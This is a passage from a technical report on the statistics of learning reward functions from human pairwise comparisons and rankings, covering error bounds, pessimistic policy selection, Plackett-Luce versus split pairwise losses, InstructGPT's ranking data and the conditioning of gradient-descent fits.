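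Two entries in the last column differ from the printed statements. The pairwise lemma has LB in its exponents where its proof has 2LB, the largest possible reward gap between two actions, so at LB = 5 the printed γ is about 150 times too large. The trajectory lemma omits the growing exponential that its proof includes.

The proof for pairs shows where each part of the bound comes from. For simplicity, suppose that Σ is invertible and λ = 0.

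1. The average loss has curvature of at least γ v·Σv along every direction v, at all weights of length at most B. The loss at ŵ therefore exceeds its tangent at w by at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ².
2. The estimate ŵ minimizes the loss, so its loss is no higher than at w. Hence (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ² is at most −g·Δ, where g is now the average gradient at w.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most √(g·Σ⁻¹g) times ‖Δ‖_Σ.
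4. The gradient g averages N independent terms, each a feature difference times a random number between −1 and 1 with mean zero. Its covariance is at most Σ/N, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels the shape of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, g·Σ⁻¹g is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/N.
5. Dividing by (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ gives the bound.

The printed proof for rankings has an error in its fourth step, where it bounds a vector with one entry for every compared pair as if the vector had only d entries. The pairwise argument fixes the error and gives the same K⁴, which Zhu and colleagues think is larger than necessary.

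The method also applies to demonstrations, but the error bound then grows in proportion to the number of feasible trajectories, which is usually too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

### Why the bounds weight the error by the covariance

The square of ‖Δ‖_Σ is the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. A small value therefore means the fit is accurate on comparisons like those in the data. The error can be small even when the weights are not identifiable, because an error along a null direction of Σ changes none of these gaps.

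In the delivery example, Σ has eigenvalues of 2 along (1, 1) and 0.02 along (1, −1). At zero weights, the typical errors along these directions are 0.05 and 0.5, which contribute 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 and 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 to the squared weighted error. The contributions are equal because the larger error occurs in the direction where the features vary less. Their total, 0.01, would be the same for any two features with a full-rank covariance, because the expected squared weighted error at zero weights in large samples is 2K/(K − 1) · d/N for any such covariance.

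The ordinary length of Δ does depend on the covariance. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then ‖Δ‖ is at most ‖Δ‖_Σ/√λ_min. In the example, this bound is 0.1/√0.02 = 0.71, and the typical error is 0.50, nearly all of it along (1, −1).

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study answers to which a privacy mechanism adds random errors. Without those errors, their bound for pairs is

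‖Δ‖ ≤ C/(γ√λ_min) · √[(d + log(1/δ))/N].

They also assume that the covariance of feature differences in the population of comparisons has no eigenvalue below some positive constant. This rules out null directions and directions that become ever rarer as the dataset grows. The constant must be small in high dimensions, because the squared length of a feature difference is at most 4L², so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 4L² and the smallest is at most 4L²/d. Chowdhury and colleagues accordingly prove that no estimator can guarantee a squared error smaller than order d²/(L²N) in the ordinary norm, compared with d/N in the weighted norm.

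Their error bound for a fit that processes each comparison once, by stochastic gradient descent, is proportional to 1/λ_min, while their bound for the full maximum likelihood fit is proportional to 1/√λ_min. Reducing the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of 100 therefore makes the one-pass bound 100 times larger and the maximum likelihood bound 10 times larger. They extend the one-pass result to single picks from K actions, if the feature differences between each pair of positions in the set satisfy the eigenvalue assumption.

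For models with free scores, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix has the same role (the smallest is always zero). It is close to zero when only a few comparisons link two large groups of items. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2020) bounds the expected squared error of multinomial logit scores by a constant divided by the product of the number of choices and the square of this eigenvalue. The constant depends on the range of the scores and the size of the largest choice set. If the graph is disconnected, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite.

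### The cost of the worst case

The bounds require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/γ². When the largest possible reward gap is large, γ is roughly the exponential of minus that gap, so the requirement grows like e^(4LB) for pairs of actions and e^(4HLB) for pairs of trajectories. Doubling the feature bound L, the weight bound B or the number of steps H squares this factor.

Longer trajectories have larger feature differences, which offset part of this. The table shows both effects for LB = 0.1, relative to one-step trajectories. The last column assumes that feature differences grow in proportion to the number of steps.

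| Steps | Largest possible gap | γ | Comparisons for equal weighted error | Comparisons for equal error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.105 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.018 | 196 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.000045 | 30 million | 12,000 |

These are properties of the guarantee and not forecasts of the error, because the proof applies the lowest possible curvature to every comparison.

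The delivery example shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose people rank the sets 600 times in total and B = 1. The longest feature vector, (2, 2), gives L = 2.83. Leaving out C and the term for δ, the ranking bound on the weighted error is about 43,000. Subtracting each set's mean from its features halves L without changing any choice, and the bound falls to about 150. Both bounds are useless, because two weight vectors of length at most 1 cannot differ by more than 2.8 in this norm. Based on the information matrix, the actual error from 600 single picks should be about 0.1.

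### Bounds that use local curvature

A better analysis would use the curvature near the true weights instead of the lowest curvature anywhere. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that self-concordance might make this possible. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) calls a curve μ self-concordant if, for some constant R, |μ″(z)| ≤ R·μ′(z) for every z. The logistic curve satisfies this with R = 1, because μ′ = p(1 − p) and μ″ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p = μ(z).

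The logarithm of the curvature can therefore change no faster than the reward gap. If every fitted gap is within 1 of the true gap, the curvature of each comparison is at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its true value. The proof above then works with the information matrix at the true weights in place of γΣ, and the error no longer contains the exponential factor. This requires enough answers to guarantee that the fitted gaps are that close.

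Most of this work concerns bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses an action, sees a random outcome and tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action. The algorithm in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) begins with an exploration phase that shrinks the set of plausible weights until their predictions differ by at most 1. After that, self-concordance adds only a constant factor. The exponential no longer affects the error rate, but it still affects the length of the exploration phase, which is proportional to the worst-case inverse curvature (written κ in bandit papers, and different from the condition number). The formula also has a constant of 336², about 113,000.

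According to *Generalized Linear Bandits*, earlier regret bounds grew in proportion to the worst-case inverse curvature, while analyses based on self-concordance achieve log T · √(cT) after T rounds, where c is the curvature at the best action. Saturation at the best action lowers regret, because a wrong choice hardly changes the probability of success where the curve is flat. Reward learning does not benefit in the same way, because flatness makes the weights harder to estimate. *Eluder dimension* (2026) also uses self-concordance to bound regret in the logistic model.

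For logistic regression, Chardon and colleagues prove sharp bounds on the excess loss when the features are normally distributed, and extend them to other distributions and to incorrect choice models. They find that when features take only two values, the estimate's behaviour depends heavily on the direction of the true weights. Near-ties probably explain this too. If each feature difference is +1 or −1 and only one feature matters, there are no near-ties, but if the same total weight is spread over many features, their effects often cancel and produce them.

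### A good fit can still give a bad policy

People usually learn a reward to choose actions with it, and the obvious method is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which the weighted error goes to zero but the greedy policy stays bad. The example has four actions, each with three features, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every action and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero, as their theory requires.

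| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.4 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂ and a single comparison between a₂ and a₃. Only the single comparison informs the first weight. With probability 0.27, the worse action a₂ wins that comparison, and the fitted first weight is then positive and limited only by the bound B = 2. In a large sample, the fitted rewards are close to those in the last column. The greedy policy picks a₁ and receives 1 less reward than it would from a₄.

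Further comparisons of a₁ and a₂ cannot correct the mistake, so the average loss tends to 0.27 as n grows. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is 0.1 for every n above 1. Its printed proof covers only n above 500, but a direct calculation gives a loss above 0.26 for every n ≥ 2.

The weighted error barely reflects the problem because the first feature varies in only one of the n comparisons. An error of 2.4 in that feature's weight adds 2.4²/n to the squared weighted error, or about 0.01 at n = 500. The smallest relevant eigenvalue of Σ is 1/n, which violates the minimum-eigenvalue assumption. When that assumption holds, the error shrinks in every direction, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that the greedy policy's loss falls like 1/√N.

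The same thing could happen in the delivery example. An error of one standard error along (1, −1) would turn the trial weights into about (−0.15, −0.85). A much longer but flatter route with features (2, −2) has the same true reward as the standard route, but its fitted reward would be 1.4 higher. A robot that searches many routes for the highest fitted reward is especially likely to find routes whose rewards are overestimated in this way.

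### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues correct for this by judging each policy by its lowest plausible reward. Let f be the bound on the weighted error and φ the policy's expected features. Minimizing the reward over all weights within f of ŵ gives

ŵ·(φ − v) − f · √[(φ − v)·(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v)],

where v is a fixed reference vector. The second term is a penalty for features that the comparisons cover poorly, and the pessimistic policy maximizes the whole expression.

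In the four-action example with v = 0, the square root is about √n for a₁ and a₂, about 1 for a₄ and 0 for a₃. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on a₁ and a₂ does not shrink, while the penalty on a₄ vanishes. The policy may choose a₃ at first, losing only 0.1, but it chooses a₄ once n is large enough.

The proof of the general guarantee splits the loss, relative to the best policy, into three parts. The method chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so this value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. With high probability, it also does not exceed the chosen policy's true value. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values, which is at most twice that policy's penalty. This means the data need to cover only the features of the best policy, not every direction. If the square root for the best policy is at most Λ,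 the loss is of order Λ√(d/N) for a fixed γ. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over all such problems.

The reference vector v matters because comparisons give information only about differences between actions. Suppose the only two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so every comparison concerns only the second feature. With v = 0 and a small λ, the penalty on both actions is very large because of their shared first feature. With v = (1, 0), the square root is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In the delivery example, that vector belongs to the standard route and is already (0, 0).

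The simulation of the four-action example used 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. As the number of comparisons grew, the weighted error of the fit and the loss of the pessimistic policy fell steadily, but the greedy policy did not improve. This confirms the theorem on a problem designed to show the difference, but does not indicate how often real datasets leave such a gap.

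The method is also hard to apply directly when the reward is a neural network. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not shrink as the data grow. They suggest that the common practice of penalizing a fine-tuned language model for moving far from the original has a similar effect to the method, because it keeps the model near responses that the data cover.

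### Errors in the features themselves

All of these bounds assume the trajectory features are known. For whole trajectories, the pessimistic method also needs each policy's expected features, which Zhu and colleagues compute from known transition probabilities. A robot with imperfect sensors may know neither its exact state nor the dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyses how this uncertainty affects the fitted weights.

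In that setting, the robot maintains a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states, and updates it after each observation with a learned model of the dynamics. Each step's features are averages over the belief. Let ε be the average belief error per step in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If step features have length at most L, the feature difference between two trajectories of H steps can be wrong by up to 4HLε. By assumption, people's answers follow the features computed from the correct beliefs.

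The resulting bound on the weighted error has three parts:

- A sampling term shrinks like √(d/N).
- A mismatch term is proportional to ε/√ζ, where ζ is a regularization constant added to every eigenvalue of the covariance.
- A regularization term is proportional to B√ζ.

Choosing ζ roughly proportional to ε makes the last two terms of order √ε. Reducing the belief error by a factor of 100 lowers this floor by a factor of 10, but collecting more comparisons does not lower it. Beyond about 1/ε comparisons, up to constants and logarithms, more accurate dynamics reduce the bound more than additional comparisons do. The first two terms also contain the inverse of the worst-case curvature, which grows exponentially in H, so this 2026 bound has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

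Belief errors could also accumulate from step to step. The paper rules this out with a condition on how quickly the influence of the system's past fades. Let a be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and b the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The condition is (1 − a)(4 − 3b) < 1. With b = 0.5, a must exceed 0.6. If the dynamics are deterministic and two states lead to different next states, a = 0 and the condition fails for every b. The paper acknowledges that this condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems, which include many robots.

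Feature errors distort the estimated weights most in directions where the features vary little. Suppose the energy differences in set B are really half as large as recorded, so the longer but flatter route is (0.1, −0.05) and the shorter but steeper one is (−0.1, 0.05). People with weights (−0.5, −0.5) then slightly prefer the shorter route. Fitting their answers to the recorded features gives weights of about (−0.63, −0.38), which makes distance appear to matter 1.7 times as much as energy. An equal error of 0.05 in the energy of set A's short detour would change its reward by only 2.5%. The standard errors would not reveal the problem, because they are calculated as if the recorded features were exact and continue to shrink as more people answer.

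## Single choices, full rankings and rankings split into pairs

The error formulas so far are in terms of the number of answers, but a ranking of nine trajectories contains far more information than a choice between two. We can calculate exactly how much more at zero weights, where all rewards are equal and every order is equally likely.

Let S be the sample covariance, with divisor K − 1, of the features of the K trajectories in one comparison set. If the trajectories are independent draws from one pool, this divisor gives S the same expected value for every K. We can therefore compare sets of different sizes by measuring the information in one answer as a multiple of S.

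### The information in one answer

At zero weights every choice probability is 1/K, so the information matrix for a single pick is the covariance of the set's features with divisor K. This equals (1 − 1/K)S, where S is the same covariance with divisor K − 1. If S counts as one unit of information, a single pick provides less than one unit, however large the set is.

For a full ranking, add up the stages:

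1. When m trajectories remain, the next choice is a pick from m. It contributes 1 − 1/m times the sample covariance of those m trajectories.
2. At equal rewards, the remaining trajectories are a random subset of the original K. The sample covariance of a random subset has expected value S.
3. Summing 1 − 1/m over m = K, K − 1, …, 1 gives K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Pairwise splitting treats a ranking of K trajectories as K(K−1)/2 separate Bradley-Terry comparisons and minimizes the sum of their losses. Zhu and colleagues analyse this estimator alongside the ordinary maximum likelihood fit to whole rankings. The pairs are not independent, because if the first trajectory beat the second and the second beat the third, the first must have beaten the third. The estimate still converges to the true weights, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the expected gradient is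 zero at those weights. But the inverse of the loss's curvature no longer gives the estimate's variance.

1. Each pair has curvature 1/4 times the square of its feature difference. Summed over all pairs, the squared differences equal K(K−1)S, so the curvature is K(K−1)/4 times S.
2. Each pair contributes half of the loser's features minus half of the winner's to the gradient. A trajectory in place r loses r − 1 pairs and wins K − r, so the coefficient of its features is r − (K+1)/2.
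3. At equal rewards the places are a random permutation. Each has variance (K²−1)/12, and any two have covariance −(K+1)/12. The covariance of the gradient is therefore K(K−1)(K+1)/12 times S.
4. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the gradient divided by the square of the curvature, or 4(K+1)/(3K(K−1)) times the inverse of S. The information is the inverse of this, 3K(K−1)/(4(K+1)) times S.

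| K | One pick | Full ranking | Split ranking | Share of the ranking's information kept by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 94% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 5.40 | 88% |

For large K the full ranking is worth about K units and the split ranking about 3K/4, so the share falls towards 75%.

Splitting rankings into pairs distorts the standard errors more than the estimate. Software that treats the pairs as independent reports a variance of 4/(K(K−1)), which is too small by a factor of (K+1)/3. At K = 9, the true variance is 3.3 times the reported one, and the standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.8. An analyst can avoid this by using the formula in step 4 with estimated covariances, or by resampling whole rankings rather than pairs.

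In the delivery example, 600 full rankings at zero weights would have information 700 along (1, 1) and 7 along (1, −1), compared with 400 and 4 for the 600 picks. Both standard errors would fall by about a quarter, but the condition number would stay at 100 because the trajectories, which determine which directions are weak, are the same.

The K − 1 neighbouring pairs in a ranking are enough to test whether a finite estimate exists, but fitting only those pairs biases the estimate. Two trajectories are neighbours only when no other trajectory ranks between them, and this selection distorts the odds that one ranks above the other. If people rank set A with the trial weights, the true reward gap between neighbouring routes is 1, but a fit to neighbouring pairs converges to about 0.80 as the number of people grows.

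### Why splitting loses information

At zero weights, each method amounts to giving every place in the ranking a score and relating these scores to the features. For K = 4 the scores are:

| Place | One pick | Full ranking | Split ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Second | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Third | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | −0.25 | −1.08 | −1.5 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs gives its places equally spaced scores, whereas the full likelihood gives last place a score larger in magnitude than that of first place. This is because Gumbel noise has a long right tail, so one lucky draw can easily put a mediocre trajectory first, but a good one rarely comes last. The share of information that splitting keeps is the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.94 here.

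Han and Xu give a related interpretation for models with one free score per item. The estimate from rankings split into pairs makes each item's average rank equal to its expected rank under the model, even though it ignores the dependence between pairs.

Their simulations allow a check on the calculation. In one design, every comparison had five items, and the true scores lay between −0.5 and 0.5, close enough to equality for the formulas to apply approximately. With 1,000 items, the average standard errors were:

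| Data used | Standard error | Ratio to full ranking | Ratio predicted at equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.124 | 1 | 1 |
| Split ranking | 0.130 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Top two places | 0.166 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| One pick | 0.234 | 1.89 | 1.84 |

The agreement is close, and for every method about 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. In a related experiment, the estimate from single picks did not exist in 3 of 300 runs, while the other estimates always existed.

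Han and Xu favour splitting because its standard errors take less time to compute. Their formula for the full ranking averages over every possible order, which took 143 seconds in this design against 7 for splitting, and they considered it impractical for horse races with up to 14 runners. The full-ranking model does not require this formula. For a linear reward with a fixed number of features, the curvature of the log-likelihood at the observed rankings also gives valid standard errors in large samples, without this averaging.

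### When choices become predictable

The figures above change when rewards differ. In set A, the sample variance of the routes' positions 0, 1 and 2 is 1, so the information about the reward gap between neighbouring routes is already in the same units.

| True reward gap | One pick | Full ranking | Split ranking | Share kept by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.167 | 1.125 | 96% |
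| 1 | 0.424 | 0.676 | 0.639 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | almost 100% |

Saturation reduces all three by a factor of roughly 100 at the largest gap. The difference between the full and split fits nearly disappears there, because a surprising ranking usually contains just one reversed pair, which both methods treat in almost the same way.

Rankings have a much larger advantage over single choices when one trajectory dominates, because the later stages of a ranking still compare the others. The table at equal rewards can therefore greatly understate what a designer gains by asking for a ranking, though it is a reasonable guide to how much is lost by splitting rankings into pairs.

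### The theorems and simulations of Zhu and colleagues

Fitting the full likelihood gives a smaller variance in large samples than splitting rankings into pairs, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Taken literally, the finite-sample bounds would favor splitting and imply that longer rankings make the full fit worse, because the bound for the full likelihood contains the factor K⁴ and the bound they prove for splitting does not.

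The factor K⁴ in the proof is the product of two factors of K². One comes from the number of pairs in a ranking. The other comes from a bound on the prediction errors for those pairs, which allows all the errors to be large and to push the weights in the same direction. In a real ranking most of the errors cancel, and at equal rewards the variance of the gradient grows only like K. The proof also uses a value for the curvature that does not grow with K, although the true curvature does. Dividing the variance of the gradient by the square of the true curvature gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/K. Between K = 2 and K = 9 this error falls by a factor of 12, while K⁴ rises by a factor of 410.

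If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, longer rankings never make the full fit less accurate in large samples, whatever the rewards are. A ranking of K trajectories includes a ranking of every smaller subset, and those smaller rankings follow the same model. Adding a trajectory to the set therefore never reduces the information about w.

The bound for splitting avoids K⁴ because its proof includes the curvature of all K(K−1)/2 pairs, which offsets the same looseness in the gradient bound. The bound still does not improve with longer rankings. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh later proved that accuracy under the Plackett-Luce model can improve with ranking length if the sets are suitably informative. In experiments from the same work, a split fit ran faster and performed better.

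The theorem on large-sample variance gives the right reason for preferring the full fit, but it overstates the advantage because its information matrix is missing a factor of ½. At K = 2 the two estimators are identical, but the printed formulas give the full fit half the variance of the other. With the factor restored, the formulas give the values in the first table when rewards are equal.

The simulations used K = 4 and K = 9, between 10 and 500 rankings, and three features, with feature values and weights drawn from a normal distribution. Both estimates converged, the full fit had the smaller error, and the difference was larger at K = 9. The calculation at equal rewards predicts that splitting increases the typical error by about 3% at K = 4 and 7% at K = 9. The simulations may not match these percentages exactly, because their typical reward gap is about 2 rather than zero.

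### InstructGPT and the split loss

Splitting rankings into pairs became familiar through InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the model's training data. To speed up collection, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt instead of comparing two. The ranking data covered 33,000 prompts.

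The developers first shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, so each response appeared in up to K − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element, which stopped the overfitting. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once per pair.

The loss also divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the loss. For a linear reward with fixed features, however, this division gives longer rankings too little weight. At equal rewards, the best weight for each pair in a ranking of K items is proportional to 1/(K+1), which still gives longer rankings more total weight. If half the rankings have four items and half have nine, dividing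 by the number of pairs keeps 75% of the information that the best weighting would keep, while weighting every pair equally keeps 94%. The statistical argument for the division is therefore weak, although a neural network that overfits repeated text may still do better with it.

### Rankings in recent reward models

Surveys from 2026 recommend the full Plackett-Luce loss mainly because current training methods already produce several responses to each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the loss a natural fit for training in the style of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of responses against each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends it but wrongly says that listwise models learn an absolute reward scale while pairwise models learn only reward differences. Both learn only differences, because adding a constant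 to every reward changes neither the ranking probabilities nor the pairwise ones.

A single ranking records only the order of the responses, although both guides also say that rankings capture how much better one response is than another. Repeated rankings do reveal the size of that gap, but so do repeated pairwise comparisons.

*ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength by ranking comparisons rather than individual responses. It uses response times to order the comparisons by how strongly people seem to prefer the winner. It then fits a Plackett-Luce model in which each comparison's score is its predicted reward gap, and adds an artificial item with score zero at the bottom of every list. A negative gap would place a comparison below that item, so the loss also trains the model to predict which response won. With a linear reward, this is the model used throughout this report, with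 feature differences in place of trajectory features. The method requires response times to be a reliable sign of preference strength.

Katkuri and colleagues compared the full and split losses using their vision-language model's rankings of three, four or five frames. They trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, with five runs for each setting. None of the nine matched comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was on a button-pressing task with rankings of five, where the full loss led to 26% success and the split loss to 7%.

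This experiment was too small to detect the effect in the table above. Splitting keeps 92% to 96% of the information for sets of this size, while the standard errors of the success rates were often above 10 percentage points. A loss of 8% of the information is therefore also unlikely to explain the gap between 26% and 7%. Longer rankings did not reliably improve the robots' performance either. On the drawer-opening task, four rankings of three frames per round led to 74% success with the full loss. Four pairwise comparisons per round led to 89%, although they carry less than half as much information by the calculation at equal rewards. Reward accuracy and robot performance are evidently only weakly related at this scale.

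*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a clearer benefit from full rankings in an experiment on trajectories. It used 25 queries in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, each with three or five options. Full rankings converged significantly faster to the true reward than single picks, and ranking three options did as well as picking from five. At equal rewards, the calculation gives 1.17 units for ranking three options and 0.80 for picking from five, so it predicts a somewhat larger advantage than the experiment found.

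### What a ranking costs the person

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but at equal rewards it provides only as much information as 12.3 separate pairwise questions with fresh trajectories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs, which is surely true, but ten independent labels would provide 5 units of information and the ranking only 2.72. Ranking five responses saves time only if it takes less than 5.4 times as long as answering one pairwise question.

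A rough model for comparing rankings with pairs counts the time a person spends watching each trajectory and making each mental comparison. Sorting nine items takes at least 18.5 comparisons on average, because there are 362,880 possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Nine-item rankings would therefore be less efficient than pairs if watching took no time, but they would provide 2.7 times as much information per minute if comparing took no time. The two methods are equally efficient when a comparison takes about 2.6 times as long as watching one trajectory. Rankings therefore suit long videos or long responses that people can judge quickly once they have seen them.

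A single pick provides less information per trajectory watched as the set grows, falling from 0.25 units for a pair to 0.19 for a set of four and 0.10 for a set of nine. Once someone has watched all nine, it is worth asking them to rank their top few, because the top three places provide 2.6 units, nearly three times as much as the top choice alone.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds rankings from explicit pairwise questions, inserting each new trajectory segment into a sorted list by comparing it with segments already there. A list of M segments yields on the order of M/log M pairs per human answer. However, if each answer is an independent logit choice, the extra pairs follow from the answers already given and add no information. The method also shows people fewer distinct segments for the same number of answers, so it builds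 several shorter lists to compensate.

The calculations so far assume that people rank the bottom of a list as carefully as the top, which may not be true. The full likelihood depends heavily on the bottom, with the last place accounting for 61% of the sum of squared scores at K = 4 and 54% at K = 9. Suppose people choose their favourite route in set A according to the trial weights but order the other two by tossing a coin. Single picks recover the true reward gap of 1, but the full-ranking fit converges to 0.55 and the split fit to 0.63. An analyst can check for this by fitting each stage separately. If the later stages give clearly smaller weights, discarding those stages is safer.

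Larger sets may also make every stage noisier. When rewards are equal, doubling the noise divides the information by four. Moving from four to nine items raises the information per trajectory watched by 43%, so a 20% increase in noise would cancel the gain.

There is little direct evidence on how reliability changes with K. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant because people can hold and process only a limited number of items, and they cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's upper limit was nine. Its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this single figure does not show whether they agreed less on longer lists. An earlier language-model project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had labelers compare four texts at a time. Agreement with the hired labelers was 38% on a sentiment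 task and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Katkuri and colleagues suggest that pairwise questions remain popular with human labelers partly because people have difficulty with subtle differences. Fatigue does not affect a vision-language model, but the model may also confuse similar images, and the best set size in their experiments varied by task. For people, rankings of about four or five trajectories seem a sensible default. They provide four to five times as much information as a pair when the trajectories have equal rewards, stay below the recommended limit of seven, and lose less than a tenth of that information if the analyst splits them into pairs.

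## How poor conditioning slows the fit

More picks make the estimate more accurate but do not change the shape of the loss. In the delivery example, κ is 100 at zero weights whether people make 600 picks or 600,000. A large κ makes the minimum slow to find. Gradient descent, the simplest fitting method, has to take steps short enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, so it makes little progress along the flattest one.

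### The rate of gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some weights and repeatedly subtracts a multiple η of the gradient, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w). Its speed near the minimum ŵ follows from the Hessian H there:

1. Close to ŵ, the gradient is approximately H(w − ŵ).
2. One step therefore multiplies the error w − ŵ by the matrix I − ηH. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the error shrinks or grows by the factor 1 − ηh.
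3. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, the error grows in the steepest direction. The usual choice, η = 1/h_max, removes the error there in a single step.
4. In the flattest direction, the factor is then 1 − h_min/h_max = 1 − 1/κ.

For large κ, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 6.9κ steps, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. In the delivery example near zero weights, the curvatures are 400 and 4, so η is 1/400. Each step then multiplies the error along (1, −1) by 0.99, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 steps. The best fixed step size, 2/(400 + 4), shrinks the error at the same rate in both directions and halves the number of steps to about 350.

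This argument treats the loss as quadratic. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) gives a short proof of a known result that does not need this assumption. If no curvature exceeds μ, a gradient step of size 1/μ lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2μ). If the curvature is at least γ in every direction that affects the loss, ‖∇L‖² is at least 2γ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. Each step therefore multiplies this gap by at most 1 − γ/μ. Null directions do not change this bound, because the gradient has no component along them.

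The problem doesn't appear in the original delivery data because the picks in set B split evenly, so a fit that starts from zero weights has no error along (1, −1) to remove. Suppose instead that 94 people pick the longer but flatter route in set B, 100 the standard route and 106 the shorter but steeper one. With set A as before, the estimate is about (−0.80, −0.20), and gradient descent from zero has to move along the flat direction, (1, −1), to fit the difference between the weights.

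### Nearly collinear features and saturation

The Hessian has the form DᵀWD, where D contains the within-set feature differences and W contains the products pⱼpₖ of choice probabilities. Either matrix can make the condition number κ large. If all sets have K trajectories, every product is 1/K² at zero reward weights, so κ there depends only on the features. At other weights, κ is at most its value at zero times the ratio of the largest product to the smallest. An analyst can therefore separate the two causes by computing κ at zero and at the fitted weights.

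The delivery example has a large κ at zero weights because distance and energy are nearly collinear within sets. Saturation alone can also raise κ. Suppose 300 people compare the standard route with (1, 0) and another 300 compare it with (0, 1). At zero weights, both curvatures are 75 and κ is 1. If the fitted weights are (−5, −0.5), the curvatures there are 2.0 and 70.5, so κ is 35 and a thousandfold reduction takes about 240 steps.

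Saturation can slow the fit even when it lowers κ. At weights of (−2.5, −2.5), both curvatures in the delivery example are about 4, so κ is about 1. But a program that starts from zero, where the curvature along (1, 1) is 400, needs a step size near 1/400 to begin safely. If it keeps that step size, it takes almost 700 steps near the minimum. A step size of 1/4 would work very well near the minimum but would go about a hundred times too far at the start. With a fixed step size, the speed of the fit depends on the largest curvature anywhere on the path divided by the smallest curvature at the estimate. A line search, which tries several step sizes at each iteration, can adapt as the curvature falls.

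### Rescaling and whitening

Many analysts divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting. For two features with within-set correlation ρ, this gives κ = (1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|) at zero weights. In the delivery example ρ is 0.98, so κ stays at 100.

Rescaling the features helps when their units differ. If the analyst records energy in units one tenth as large, κ rises to about 2,600, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 18,000 steps. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation brings κ back to 100.

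Whitening removes the correlation as well:

1. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the within-set covariance, and discard any direction with eigenvalue zero.
2. Replace the features by their coordinates along the remaining eigenvectors, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue.
3. Fit weights to the new features, then convert them back to the original ones.

In the delivery example, one new feature is a multiple of distance plus energy, and the other is a multiple of distance minus energy. At zero weights, the 600 picks give a curvature of 600 in every direction, so one step of size 1/600 reaches the minimum of the quadratic approximation. Near (−0.5, −0.5), saturation lowers one of the curvatures to 382. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.36, so a thousandfold reduction takes 7 steps.

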